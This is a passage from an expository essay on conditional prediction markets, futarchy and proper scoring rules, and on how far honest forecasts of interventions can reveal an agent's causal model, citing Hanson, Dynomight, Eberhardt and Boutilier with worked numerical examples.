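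The theorem also doesn't show that the market will choose badly. A government that only wants to choose the best policy doesn't need accurate prices, as long as they rank the policies correctly.

### Two coins and a market test

Dynomight answered this point with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on both, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price. They pay $1 per share if it lands heads and refund bets on the other coin. Anyone choosing now should choose A, but a trader who expects others to find out which way B lands should pay more for B. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will stand, whereas if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

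Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned this into a real market. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes Dynomight's account of the rules, under which the organiser would reveal the nature of coin B twenty-four hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed B's price to about 90 per cent, far above A's, though everyone knew that A had the better chance. Another user opened derivative markets on the two prices to try to close the gap, but it remained.

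The price of 90 per cent makes sense as a conditional forecast. If traders were certain that the market would flip the right coin after the announcement, a share in B would be worth $1, because B would be flipped only if it always landed heads. A price of 90 cents is consistent with traders thinking there is about a 14 per cent chance that the market will flip the wrong coin even after the announcement. The price is 31 percentage points too high as a forecast of what would follow from flipping B.

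Still, the inflated price did no harm in this design, because everyone would know the truth about B by the close. Waiting for the announcement and then flipping the right coin gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.84, much better than flipping A at once. Dynomight accepted that the prices reflected causal effects when the market closed.

Critics on the forum LessWrong offered a general reason to expect this. They argued that a trader can safely overpay for an option only while other people's bids will decide whether it wins. Suppose the organisers flip a coin if its price closes above 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. The trader might pay 45 cents, reasoning that the price will pass 50 only if better-informed people push it there. But a trader whose own bid takes the price from 49 to 51 has learned nothing from the move and should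 expect to lose money. The critics concluded that losing options might be overpriced, but that nobody has a reason to push the wrong option into first place. Dynomight replied that this argument works for a trader who knows their bid is the last, and that a market in which everyone waits for the last second combines people's knowledge poorly.

A second version of the coin example shows where the critics' argument fails. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the market at once, and if it is 2, they reveal the nature of coin B. Until one of these happens, each is equally likely to come first. Suppose traders expect B to have the higher price if the close comes first. Bets on B then stand with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and they stand and win with probability 0.59. A share in B is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, compared with 60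 cents for A.

Here a trader profits even by pushing the worse coin into first place. Somebody who pays 65 cents for B loses 6 cents on average if the close comes first. If the announcement comes first, they gain 35 cents when B is the heads coin and lose nothing when it isn't. Across both cases, they gain about 7 cents on average. If the market then closes before the announcement, the organisers flip B instead of A. In this example that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but a trader could profit from pushing B above A as long as B had more than about a 43 per cent chance of being the heads coin.

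The Manifold newsletter called the test artificial, because traders knew the exact odds and that the organiser would reveal a crucial fact before the close. It compared the flaw to gerrymandering, a serious problem for republics but not a reason to give them up. It also reported a second experiment, in which market prices determined Manifold's moves in seven rounds of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. Manifold won 4–3, which is very weak evidence, since a player who moved at random would win such a match half the time. The match also can't reveal confounding by the designer's information, because Tumbles fixed each move before the betting began and prices alone determined Manifold's reply.

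*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites some evidence from Ford, where employees used internal markets to bet on how much interest customers would show in a new feature if Ford tested it. In a study of these markets, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low prices did much worse than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test an apparently silly feature only if it knew something in the feature's favour. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that Ford never showed some of these features to customers and may have unwound the bets on them, which could explain the results without any such reasoning.

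### Putting the decision right after the price

Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin examples are badly biased, and attributes the bias to the order of events. Traders set a price, then information arrives, and then somebody decides using that information. Hanson advises avoiding this order. If no new information can reach the decision-maker after the last bet, traders can't learn anything from the decision that they haven't already learned from the prices.

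Hanson proposed two ways to achieve this in 2006. People who know what the decision maker knows should be allowed to trade, so that the price reflects their information. The organisers should also announce the time of the decision just before it happens, so traders needn't fear that the decision will rest on later news. For cases like the second coin example, where nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson now suggests a separate market each day with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on flipping B today would then stand only if the organisers flipped B today, before any announcement, and would be worth 59 cents.

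In the advertising example, the manager would trade on what the order book shows before deciding. In a strong month, both prices should move to 0.8, correctly implying that the campaign has no effect. But if the manager always runs a campaign in strong months, the price for no campaign is never tested, so traders who get it wrong lose nothing. Letting insiders trade removes the confounding but doesn't provide full support, which requires every option to have some chance of being chosen.

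Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2026), uses timing differently, for elections, where nobody can trade on behalf of the voters. In his example, there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody strikes oil before the election. Without oil, the economy will grow by 5 per cent under the Democrats and 2 per cent under the Republicans. With oil, it will grow by 10 and 7 per cent. Growth is therefore 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats' policies either way. But oil also raises the Republicans' chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, so a Republican victory is evidence of oil. Ordinary conditional prices would therefore be about 5.3 per cent for the Democrats and 3.9 per cent for the Republicans, a gap of only 1.4 points.

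Alexander suggests a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first pair's prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil. The average price that day will be 6.25 per cent for the Democrats and 3.25 per cent for the Republicans, a gap of the full 3 points. The organisers can settle these bets whoever wins, because both prices exist on that day. Some bias remains if voters act on things traders still don't know, such as how well their own households are doing.

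The mathematical part of Hanson's position is sound. A conditional forecast equals an effect forecast if the decision is independent of the outcome's other causes given what the trader knows, and if both options remain possible. Whether a real organisation can meet these conditions is a practical question. For example, a minister who has read a confidential briefing would have to trade on it, or let somebody else do so, and then learn nothing more before deciding. Hanson concedes that theory can only partly answer this question, and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

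### Whether randomising defeats the purpose

A designer who can't keep its own information out of the decision needs a random draw, and must choose carefully which cases to score. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of accepted proposals. Suppose the advertising manager accepts every campaign in a strong month, except for a random 5 per cent, and rejects every campaign in a weak one. Over 2,000 months, half of them strong, this produces 50 random rejections and 1,000 deliberate ones. If the manager scores all of them, the honest forecast given no campaign is (50 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,050, or about 0.23, close to the 0.2 it would be without random rejections. If the manager scores only the random rejections, it is 0.8, the same as the forecast given a campaign.

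A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random draw for Hanson's scheme to work. It would if a manager with private information makes the decision, but not if the decision depends only on prices. In that case, traders know that the organisers will reject a proposal with a favourable closing price only at random.

Dynomight proposed a scheme like Hanson's two dice, but with a single 20-sided die. The bets stand, and a coin flip makes the decision, only if the die lands on 20. Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomise its decision about a no-fly zone, but suggests a use in which random choices would do little damage. A funder collects a hundred proposals for expensive medical or social trials, opens markets on their results, and funds 5 per cent at random to settle the bets. The funder then uses the prices to help choose which others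 to fund.

*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no such scheme can rescue futarchy. It imagines a proposal to build a bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull would be a waste of money, but traders might think that a country would approve it only in good times. They would then forecast higher national welfare given approval than given rejection, and the government would build it. A bailout could be rejected because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming, which lowers the forecast given approval.

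Suppose that welfare is 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times, that each is equally likely, and that the bull lowers welfare by 0.1. If the chance of approval is 0.75 in good times and 0.25 in bad times, the conditional forecasts are 0.55 with the bull and 0.35 without it. The misleading part of this gap is 0.3, and letting a coin decide a share ε of all cases multiplies it by 1 − ε. With ε at 5 per cent, the bull's apparent advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.185. More than two thirds of all decisions would have to be random before the forecast with the bull fell below the forecast without it.

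This calculation is correct if every case counts and approval follows the state of the economy. The advertising example gave a forecast of 0.785 for the same reason. But the article also claims that a market in full control of the decision would create this link by itself, through traders' shared beliefs about what approval means. That is harder to accept, because traders can see which option is ahead just before the close. If the bull is ahead and only a coin can stop it, rejection is no longer evidence about the economy, and a trader can expect to profit by buying the underpriced contracts on rejection. Without the coin, those contracts would certainly be refunded, so the shared belief could survive. A small random share can therefore help more than the formula suggests, provided that the stakes are large enough to make such an unlikely payoff worth pursuing and that no news arrives between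 the last bets and the decision.

The article makes a different objection to schemes like Dynomight's die. It accepts that bets which stand only after a coin toss should reveal causal beliefs, but says that traders will again price in the designer's behaviour once the designer starts to follow the prices in the cases where bets are refunded. This is a mistake for traders who want only to profit from their bets, because what the designer does in those cases can't affect their winnings. The article also claims that no payout can both reveal causal beliefs and let the designer act on them. That is false as a general statement, because payments divided by the chance of the action do both.

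The objection has more force when traders gain from the decision itself. In the article's example, two firms compete for a government contract. Bets stand in 1 per cent of cases, and in the rest the government follows the higher price about 80 per cent of the time. A firm that keeps its own price high wins the contract in 79 per cent of cases and puts its money at risk in only 0.5 per cent. It could stake nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still break even on average. Larger payouts would give other traders more reason to bet against the firm, but those traders would need enough capital to do so.

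The article concludes that if prices don't influence decisions, futarchy is just a randomised trial that people can bet on. This is a serious criticism of futarchy as a system of government, but not as a method for eliciting beliefs.

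## What truthful forecasts reveal about the causal model

Suppose the incentives work and every forecast is honest. If the designer only wants to know what the agent thinks exercise does to sleep, comparing the forecasts for do(X=1) and do(X=0) is enough, without further assumptions. But the designer may want the agent's whole causal model, for example to work out what the agent would predict for an intervention that isn't on the list. That requires *identification*, which means that only one causal model fits the forecasts.

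### The direction of an arrow

An agent that believes M1, in which exercise causes good sleep, makes different forecasts for do(X=1) and do(X=0), which reveals the arrow from X to Y. An agent that believes M2, in which good sleep causes exercise, forecasts 0.5 for both. An agent that thinks exercise and sleep are unrelated does the same, so these forecasts don't distinguish the last two beliefs.

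In *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) use a two-variable case like this one to show why it isn't enough to intervene on the same variable every time. An experiment that sets X reveals nothing about X's usual causes. They call a set of interventions *conservative* if, for every variable, at least one intervention does not set that variable.

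The designer can meet this condition by adding do(Y=1) to the list. The believer in M2 then gives exercise a 0.8 chance, while the agent that sees no connection gives it 0.5. The designer can instead include "do nothing" in the lottery and ask how likely somebody is to both exercise and sleep well on an ordinary day. The believer in M2 answers 0.4 and the other agent 0.25.

### Direct and indirect causes

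Let Z be a third variable that is 1 if the person feels alert the next day. Three agents all believe M1 about exercise and sleep, but they disagree about alertness.

- Anna thinks that only sleep matters. The chance of feeling alert is 0.75 after good sleep and 0.25 after bad sleep.
- Ben thinks that only exercise matters. The chance is 0.65 with exercise and 0.35 without.
- Cara thinks that sleep helps but exercise is tiring. The chance starts at 0.4, rises by 0.5 after good sleep and falls by 0.3 after exercise.

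The table shows the chance of feeling alert that each of them forecasts.

| Intervention | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=1) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| do(X=0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| do(Y=1) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| do(Y=0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| do(X=1, Y=1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| do(X=0, Y=1) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

Anna and Ben agree about what exercise does to alertness, but Anna thinks it works through sleep and Ben thinks it works directly. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, point out that randomising a variable shows what it influences but not, on its own, which of those influences are direct. The last two rows of the table do show this, because they come from *joint interventions*, which set two or more variables at once. With sleep held fixed, exercise makes no difference to Anna's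 forecast but a large difference to Ben's.

In Cara's forecasts, two paths cancel. Exercise raises the chance of good sleep by 0.6, which raises the chance of alertness by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and tiredness lowers it by the same 0.3. A designer who compares only do(X=1) with do(X=0) will conclude that Cara thinks exercise has no effect on alertness, although the joint interventions show that she thinks it has a large one.

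A careful designer could have caught this without a joint intervention. According to Cara, exercise makes good sleep more likely, and good sleep makes alertness more likely. If exercise worked only through sleep, her forecast of alertness under do(X=1) would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. It is 0.5, so exercise must also affect alertness by another path, assuming that nothing else affects both sleep and alertness.

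Cancellation can also hide every effect at once. Suppose a hall light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If the designer sets only one switch, the forecast probability that the light is on is 0.5, regardless of which switch is set or in which position. To discover that either switch affects the light, the designer must set both, or set one and ask for a joint forecast of the light and the other switch.

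### Hidden common causes

A variable the designer can't observe may influence two that the designer can. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) constructs two models to show how much harder this makes identification. In both, x affects y and y affects z. One hidden coin influences x and z, and another influences y and z. The only difference in structure is that in one model x also affects z directly.

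Eberhardt chose the numbers so that the two models give the same probability for every combination of x, y and z, both without an intervention and after any intervention on a single variable. No calculation from those probabilities can therefore tell the models apart, including the one that revealed Cara's second path. Their predictions differ only if somebody sets both x to 0 and y to 1. The chance that z=1 is then 0.8 in the model without the direct arrow and 0.7775 in the other. Under the quadratic score, an agent that reports one of these numbers while believing the other loses about 0.0005, or 5 cents if the top score pays $100.

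In a third model, x affects z for every combination of the hidden coins, but no intervention on x, y and z, even a joint one, can distinguish this model from the one with no direct arrow. With y set to 1, x raises the chance of z by 0.1 or 0.025 for two of the four combinations and lowers it by the same amounts for the other two, so the effects average to zero.

Eberhardt concludes that experiments can't be a gold standard for causal discovery without assumptions about the causal model. He is criticising the philosopher James Woodward's definition, by which X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y, or its probabilities, while interventions hold all the other variables fixed. Schenone defines causes in much the same way, with bets in place of data. By Woodward's definition, x is not a direct cause of z in the third model if the variables are x, y and z, but it becomes one if the two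 coins are added to the list, which is awkward for a definition of causation. A designer can therefore describe an agent's causal beliefs only relative to the variables the designer thought to ask about.

A strong assumption about the form of the mechanisms can make up for missing interventions. In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term. If changing x by one unit changes y by a, and changing y by one unit changes z by b, then the path through y contributes a × b to the effect of x on z, and the rest is the direct effect. Eberhardt reports that with linear mechanisms, interventions on one variable at a time are enough to find the whole graph, even if there are hidden common causes, loops and paths that cancel. But a designer who assumes linearity is making an assumption about how the agent thinks.

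If the causal graph can contain loops, the designer must test separately whether X affects Y and whether Y affects X. Without loops, finding that X affects Y would rule out the reverse. If the designer asks only for forecasts of ordinary days, it may not even learn which pairs of variables are directly linked, because different graphs with loops can imply the same pattern of dependence.

### How many interventions the designer must list

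The obvious way to find every direct cause is to take each pair of variables, change one, and watch whether the other responds while the rest are held fixed, repeating this for every combination of values of the rest. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this would take up to 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each.

N − 1 experiments that each randomise one variable provably reveal the causal graph of N variables, for any N greater than 2, if there are no loops, exact cancellations or hidden common causes. Nine are therefore enough for ten variables. Each experiment shows which variables the randomised one affects. It also shows which of the remaining variables are directly linked, because directly linked variables remain statistically dependent whichever others one controls for. The last variable needs no experiment, because the designer has already tested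 each of its links by randomising the variable at the other end. Two variables can require two experiments, as the comparison of M2 with no connection showed.

In the worst case, no method that randomises one variable at a time can do better, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. This suits a designer that must publish its list of interventions before it hears any forecasts.

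Joint interventions shorten the list much further. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005) that log₂N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are always enough under the same assumptions, so four are enough for ten genes.

To see why, suppose eight variables are labelled in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose label has a 1 in the first place, the second does the same for the second place, and the third for the third place. Any two labels differ in at least one place, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other, which shows whether the randomised variable affects the other. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so the designer needs a fourth, purely observational experiment to find out whether anything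 affects it. With seven variables, the designer can leave out the label 111 and use only three experiments.

If the designer can randomise at most k variables at once, and k is less than half of N, the number becomes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂k.

With 16 variables, the designer needs 15 experiments if they can set only one variable at a time, 7 if they can set up to four, and 5 if there is no limit.

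These results carry over to elicitation, with two changes that help the designer. The designer has to list all the experiments but carry out only one, whereas a scientist has to run them all. The proofs also assume no sampling error, which is unrealistic for a laboratory but natural for beliefs, since the agent reports its probabilities directly. Rounding is still a concern, because an agent that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent would report 0.8 for both of the values that separate Eberhardt's two models.

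The forecasts are long because, for each setting of the randomised variables, the agent must give a probability for every combination of values of the other variables. With ten variables that each take two values, one experiment requires about a thousand probabilities, whether it randomises one variable or five.

Hidden common causes also eliminate most of the reduction in the number of experiments. In 2005, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂N experiments on several variables at once, would still be enough. Eberhardt later refuted this with counterexamples. In the worst case, the designer needs at least N experiments, including one that sets every variable except one. With ten variables, few designers could honour a lottery that might require them to set nine at once.

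### Graphs that the list can't separate

A designer that can't list enough interventions may still learn part of the graph. Hauser and Bühlmann work out which part. They assume that there are no loops or hidden common causes and that the list is conservative. Two graphs are then inseparable if and only if they meet three conditions:

- They link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
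- They have the same *v-structures*, places where two variables that are not linked to each other both point to a third.
- For each intervention on the list, they still link the same pairs after one deletes all arrows into the variables it sets.

The third condition implies that an intervention reveals the direction of every arrow between a variable it sets and one it leaves alone.

For example, the graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z link the same pairs and have no v-structures, so forecasts of days without interventions can't distinguish them. If the designer adds interventions on X, the forecasts also reveal the direction of the arrow between X and Y, which separates the first graph from the other two but doesn't tell those two apart. Interventions on Y reveal the direction of both arrows and so distinguish all three graphs.

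Calling the graphs inseparable means that for any agent that believes one of them, there could be another agent that believes a different one and gives exactly the same forecasts for every intervention on the list. For example, an agent that believes X←Y←Z and one that believes X←Y→Z could agree about everything the designer asked but disagree about what would happen to Y if somebody set Z.

*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) compares choosing experiments to playing Twenty Questions, where a good question splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. If the three graphs are equally likely, an intervention on Y provides 1.58 bits of information and one on X only 0.92. The paper's method is for learning about the world, but a designer with some idea of what the agent might believe could use it to shorten the list.

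### An agent that is unsure of its model

So far we have assumed that the agent is certain of its causal model. In *Active Bayesian Causal Inference*, Toth, Lorch and colleagues (2022) represent uncertainty about the model as a probability distribution over causal models. An uncertain agent's forecast of an effect is then the average of the individual models' forecasts, weighted by each model's probability.

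Agents with different causal beliefs can make the same forecast. The agent that gives M1 and M2 equal chances forecasts 0.65 for good sleep under do(X=1), but so does an agent that is certain the chance is exactly 0.65. The designer can tell them apart by asking about two people at once. Suppose the designer will make both people exercise, the same causal model applies to both, and all outside influences on their sleep are independent.

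| Outcome | Certain of 0.65 | Unsure between 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sleep well | 0.4225 | 0.445 |
| One sleeps well | 0.455 | 0.41 |
| Neither sleeps well | 0.1225 | 0.145 |

To forecast the probability that both people sleep well, the certain agent multiplies 0.65 by 0.65, while the unsure agent averages 0.8² and 0.5². The unsure agent treats one person's good sleep as evidence for M1, which raises its forecast for the other person from 0.65 to about 0.68. The certain agent's forecast for the other person stays at 0.65.

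The difference between the two forecasts that both people sleep well, 0.0225, is the variance of the unsure agent's belief about the chance of good sleep. The unsure agent gives a probability of 0.3185 that three people all sleep well. If the designer knows that the agent considers only two values of this chance possible, the designer can work out from the forecasts for one, two and three people (0.65, 0.445 and 0.3185) that the values are 0.8 and 0.5 and that the agent thinks them equally likely.

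The incentive to get this right is weak. Under the quadratic score with a top payment of $100, an unsure agent that reports 0.4225 instead of 0.445 loses only 5 cents on average. Larger groups strengthen the incentive, but the designer has to make more people exercise. For the probability that at least eight people out of ten will sleep well, the certain agent gives 0.26 and the unsure agent gives 0.37. Reporting one instead of the other loses about a dollar on average.

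Forecasts that combine different interventions show how the agent's doubts about their effects are related. By Schenone's definition, the agent that is unsure between M1 and M2 appears to believe in a loop. Suppose the designer makes one person exercise and makes another sleep well, and asks for the probability that the first sleeps well and the second exercises. An agent that really believes in a loop, and is certain that each of these results has a 0.65 chance, answers 0.65², or 0.4225. The unsure agent, which treats evidence for one effect as evidence against the other, answers 0.4, because the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 if M1 is true and 0.5 × 0.8 if M2 is true.

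### Forecasts for repeated runs

The theory behind these examples starts from *exchangeability*. A sequence of results is exchangeable for an agent if their order makes no difference to the probabilities the agent assigns. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti published the theorem that an agent who considers an endless sequence exchangeable acts as if the results were independent and each had the same fixed but unknown chance. Forecasts for longer and longer runs therefore reveal the agent's whole belief about that chance.

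In *Do Finetti*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend this to interventions. They prove that the agent forecasts the same effect for the same intervention in every run, but that its forecast for one run can change once it knows the result of another. Their example is an urn with left and right compartments, each containing black and white balls. In each round, somebody draws one ball from each side. X is 1 if the left ball is black, and Y is 1 if the colours differ. The experimenter sees X and Y but not the balls, then returns each ball to its side with another of the same colour.

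An observer can learn about the effect of an intervention from rounds in which nobody intervenes. Suppose each side starts with one black ball and one white ball. Before the first round, Y=1 has probability 0.5 under an intervention that makes the left ball white. Three rounds without intervention then give X=1 and Y=0, so both balls must have been black each time. The right side now contains four black balls and one white ball, and Y=1 has probability 0.8 under the same intervention.

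Repeated runs can reveal the direction of an arrow even without an intervention. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that is unsure how often the cause occurs and how the effect depends on it, and whose beliefs about the two are independent. Suppose the agent knows one person's X and is predicting that person's Y. Learning another person's X doesn't help if X causes Y, but generally does if Y causes X.

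Suppose one agent thinks exercise causes good sleep, and that 80 per cent of people exercise in half of all towns and 20 per cent in the rest. Another thinks good sleep causes exercise, and that 80 per cent of people sleep well in half of all towns and 20 per cent in the rest. Otherwise they agree with M1 and M2 respectively. If they hear that a woman in an unfamiliar town exercises, both give her a 0.8 chance of sleeping well. When they then hear that her neighbour exercises too, the first agent still says 0.8, but the second concludes that most people in this town probably sleep well, and raises its forecast for the woman to 0.86.

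In simulations with two observations from each environment, Guo and colleagues' method identified the right direction every time as the number of environments grew towards 4,000. An elicitation needs far less data, because the agent can state how it would react to the news about the neighbour. But the method depends on the agent treating the two questions as separate. An agent might think that exercise is more common in towns where it works better, perhaps because those towns have better gyms. It would then react to the news about the neighbour even though it believes that exercise causes good sleep. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it doesn't work on an agent that is already certain of all the probabilities.

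### Forecasting one's own forecasts

The designer can ask the agent how it expects its forecast to change, instead of describing several runs in advance. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) studies an agent that will receive private information before the outcome is known. Suppose the agent will read a study that shows whether M1 or M2 is true, and the designer will then make somebody exercise. The unsure agent expects its forecast to become either 0.8 or 0.5, while the agent certain of 0.65 expects no change.

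If the designer scores the agent's forecast before and after it reads the study, the designer learns only the average of the later forecasts that the agent expected to make. The designer also cannot pay the agent for predicting its own later forecast, because the agent controls that forecast. Chambers and Lambert show that the agent would shade its later report. A small lie lowers its quadratic score very little, but it can gain more by making the earlier prediction look more accurate.

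Their solution is to give the agent a choice whose value depends on what it expects to learn. The agent first states how likely it is to make each possible forecast later. The designer draws two random amounts, A and B, between $0 and $1. The agent either receives A at once or waits. If it waits, it reads the study and then chooses between receiving B for certain and receiving $1 if the person sleeps well. The designer uses the agent's stated expectations to decide whether A or waiting is better for the agent.

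Suppose B is $0.60. The certain agent would choose the bet on good sleep, so waiting is worth $0.65. The unsure agent would choose the bet if M1 turned out to be true and the $0.60 otherwise, so waiting is worth (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = $0.70. If A is $0.68, the certain agent should take it and the unsure agent should wait. Any false statement about an agent's expectations leads to the wrong choice for some values of A and B, so truthful reporting is the only optimal strategy. Because B can take any value, the value of waiting at each B reveals the whole distribution of later forecasts.

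This method measures how much the agent expects to learn, which is not quite the same as how unsure it is. If the study is worthless, even the unsure agent expects its forecast to stay at 0.65. When the new information is a public result, such as how well the first of two people slept, the designer can simply score a forecast of both results. Chambers and Lambert's method is more useful when the designer can't see what the agent learns, or can't tell how the agent will interpret it.

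### What would have happened otherwise

Causal models also imply answers to *counterfactual* questions, which are about a case that has already happened. For example, if a man exercised yesterday and slept badly, would he have slept well if he hadn't exercised? Forecasts of interventions do not always determine the answer, even if they are honest and complete.

Let U be a fair coin flip that nobody can see. One agent believes that Y = U, so exercise (X) has no effect on sleep (Y). Another believes that Y = X xor U, which means that the person sleeps well if exactly one of X and U is 1, just as a hall light with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. Here, one of the switches is hidden.

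| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good sleep under do(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of good sleep under do(X=0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that changing X would have changed Y | 0 | 1 |

Both agents also make the same forecasts for ordinary days, and for any number of repeated runs if each run uses a new coin. Yet the first thinks exercise never affects sleep, and the second thinks it affects everybody's sleep every night. No payment can distinguish them, because nobody can observe how the same person would have slept on the same night both with and without exercise. Halpern and Piermont's agents could reveal the difference, but only through their preferences between plans that depend on the value of U.

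If U is a lasting trait instead of a new coin flip each night, the designer can learn more by stopping somebody from exercising one night and making them exercise the next. The first agent predicts the same sleep on both nights and the second predicts opposite results, so an ordinary score for a joint forecast will distinguish the two agents. This answers the original question only if the agent believes that nothing else that matters changed between the two nights.

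The problem also arises when effects don't cancel exactly. M1's chances of good sleep, 0.8 with exercise and 0.2 without, fit more than one account of how exercise affects individuals. Exercise might help 80 per cent of people to sleep and keep the other 20 per cent awake, or it might help 60 per cent, while 20 per cent always sleep well and 20 per cent never do. A designer deciding whether to make everybody exercise doesn't need to know which account the agent believes. But if the designer asks whether exercise caused a particular woman who exercised to sleep well, an agent that believes M1 can consistently give any probability from 75 to 100 per cent.

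## What the agent wants besides the score

Apart from a few warnings, we have so far assumed that the agent cares only about its expected score, has no power over the outcome, and trusts the designer's lottery. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

### A stake in the report

Suppose the designer asks a gym owner how likely a person would be to sleep well under do(X=1), in which somebody makes the person exercise. The designer will publish the forecast, and a higher number will bring the gym more customers. Let k be the owner's benefit per unit of the report, so that raising the forecast from 0 to 1 is worth k. The designer carries out do(X=1) with probability q and then pays b times the quadratic score. If the owner believes p and reports r, the part of the expected payoff that depends on the report is

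kr − bq(r − p)².

As r rises above p, the benefit grows at the constant rate k, while the expected penalty grows at the rate 2bq(r − p). The owner does best where the two rates are equal, at

r = p + k/(2bq).

If b is $10, k is $1 and the test is certain to happen, the bias is 0.05, so an owner who believes in M1 reports 0.85 instead of 0.8. If the test has only a 0.02 chance of happening, the formula gives a bias of 2.5. The owner then reports 1, the highest possible number, whatever they believe about exercise.

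Dividing the score by q brings the bias back to 0.05 but raises the top payment from $10 to $500. The remaining bias depends on the ratio of k to b, so reducing it to 0.01 would take a top payment of $2,500.

The owner may also want life without exercise to look bad. If lowering the forecast for do(X=0) is worth just as much to them, they report 0.15 instead of 0.2, and the apparent effect of exercise grows from 0.6 to 0.7. A stake that raised both forecasts equally would leave the difference between them unchanged.

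*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives a general formula for small stakes, in which the bias equals the benefit per unit of report divided by the curvature of the expected score. The quadratic score has the same curvature everywhere, so a constant benefit per unit shifts every report by the same amount. A designer who knows k can subtract the shift, unless the report has reached 0 or 1.

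The logarithmic score keeps more information when a test is unlikely, because its penalty for false certainty has no limit. With natural logarithms, b = 10, k = 1 and q = 0.02, a gym owner who believes M1 reports 0.97 and one who believes M2 reports 0.91. Both exaggerate greatly, but a designer who knows the stake can still work out what each believes from the report.

### Compensating the agent

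Some agents care about what the designer does rather than about the report itself. This matters when the designer acts on the forecasts, but it does no harm when the lottery's probabilities are fixed, because then no report can change the draw.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.5, and the forecaster gets $1 if she does. The quadratic score again has a weight of $10. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 expects to lose about 10 × 0.1² = $0.10 in score by reporting slightly more than 0.5, but gains $1 from the rental. The forecaster expects to earn more by lying for any belief between about 0.18 and 0.5.

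Boutilier proposes deducting $1 from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor rents the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain from the rental, which leaves an ordinary score. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the agent, given the outcome.

The mayor can see whether it rains no matter where the ceremony is held, but a designer who asks about causal effects sees only the result of the action taken. The two remedies can be combined. If action a is taken with probability q_a and is worth v_a to the agent, the designer pays S/q_a − v_a when a is taken. The agent's benefit from the action cancels the deduction, and its expected total is again the sum of the expected scores for all the actions.

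To use such a rule, the designer must know what each decision is worth to the agent in money, and how that value varies with the outcome. Only differences in value between decisions matter. If the forecaster enjoys sunshine, the mayor can ignore this, because no report can bring more of it. The agent needs to know much less. It doesn't have to know in advance how the mayor will decide, as long as it can check afterwards what the mayor did.

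The agent must also be willing to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway might prefer to keep quiet and collect the $1. To prevent this, the designer must make honest forecasting worth at least as much to the agent as its favourite decision, whatever the agent believes. This costs least when the agent has little stake in the decision or shares the designer's interests. An employer can also require staff to give forecasts.

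People rarely know someone else's interests exactly. In another of Boutilier's examples, a company's strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a product the division would develop. The head would gain influence if the company went ahead, but the officer can only guess how much that is worth to the head. If the officer knows each such value to within δ dollars and always deducts the lowest possible value, the head can gain at most δ by lying. Under a quadratic score with weight b, the head's report is then within √(δ/b) of the head's true belief. With δ = $1,000 and b = $10,000, this bound is 0.32, which is nearly useless, and reducing it to 0.03 would take payments a hundred times as large.

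Lying harms the company's decision less than it harms the forecast. The head gains from a lie only if it changes what the company does, so the head is tempted to lie only when their belief is near the officer's threshold, where the two options are almost equally good for the company.

### Many experts with interests of their own

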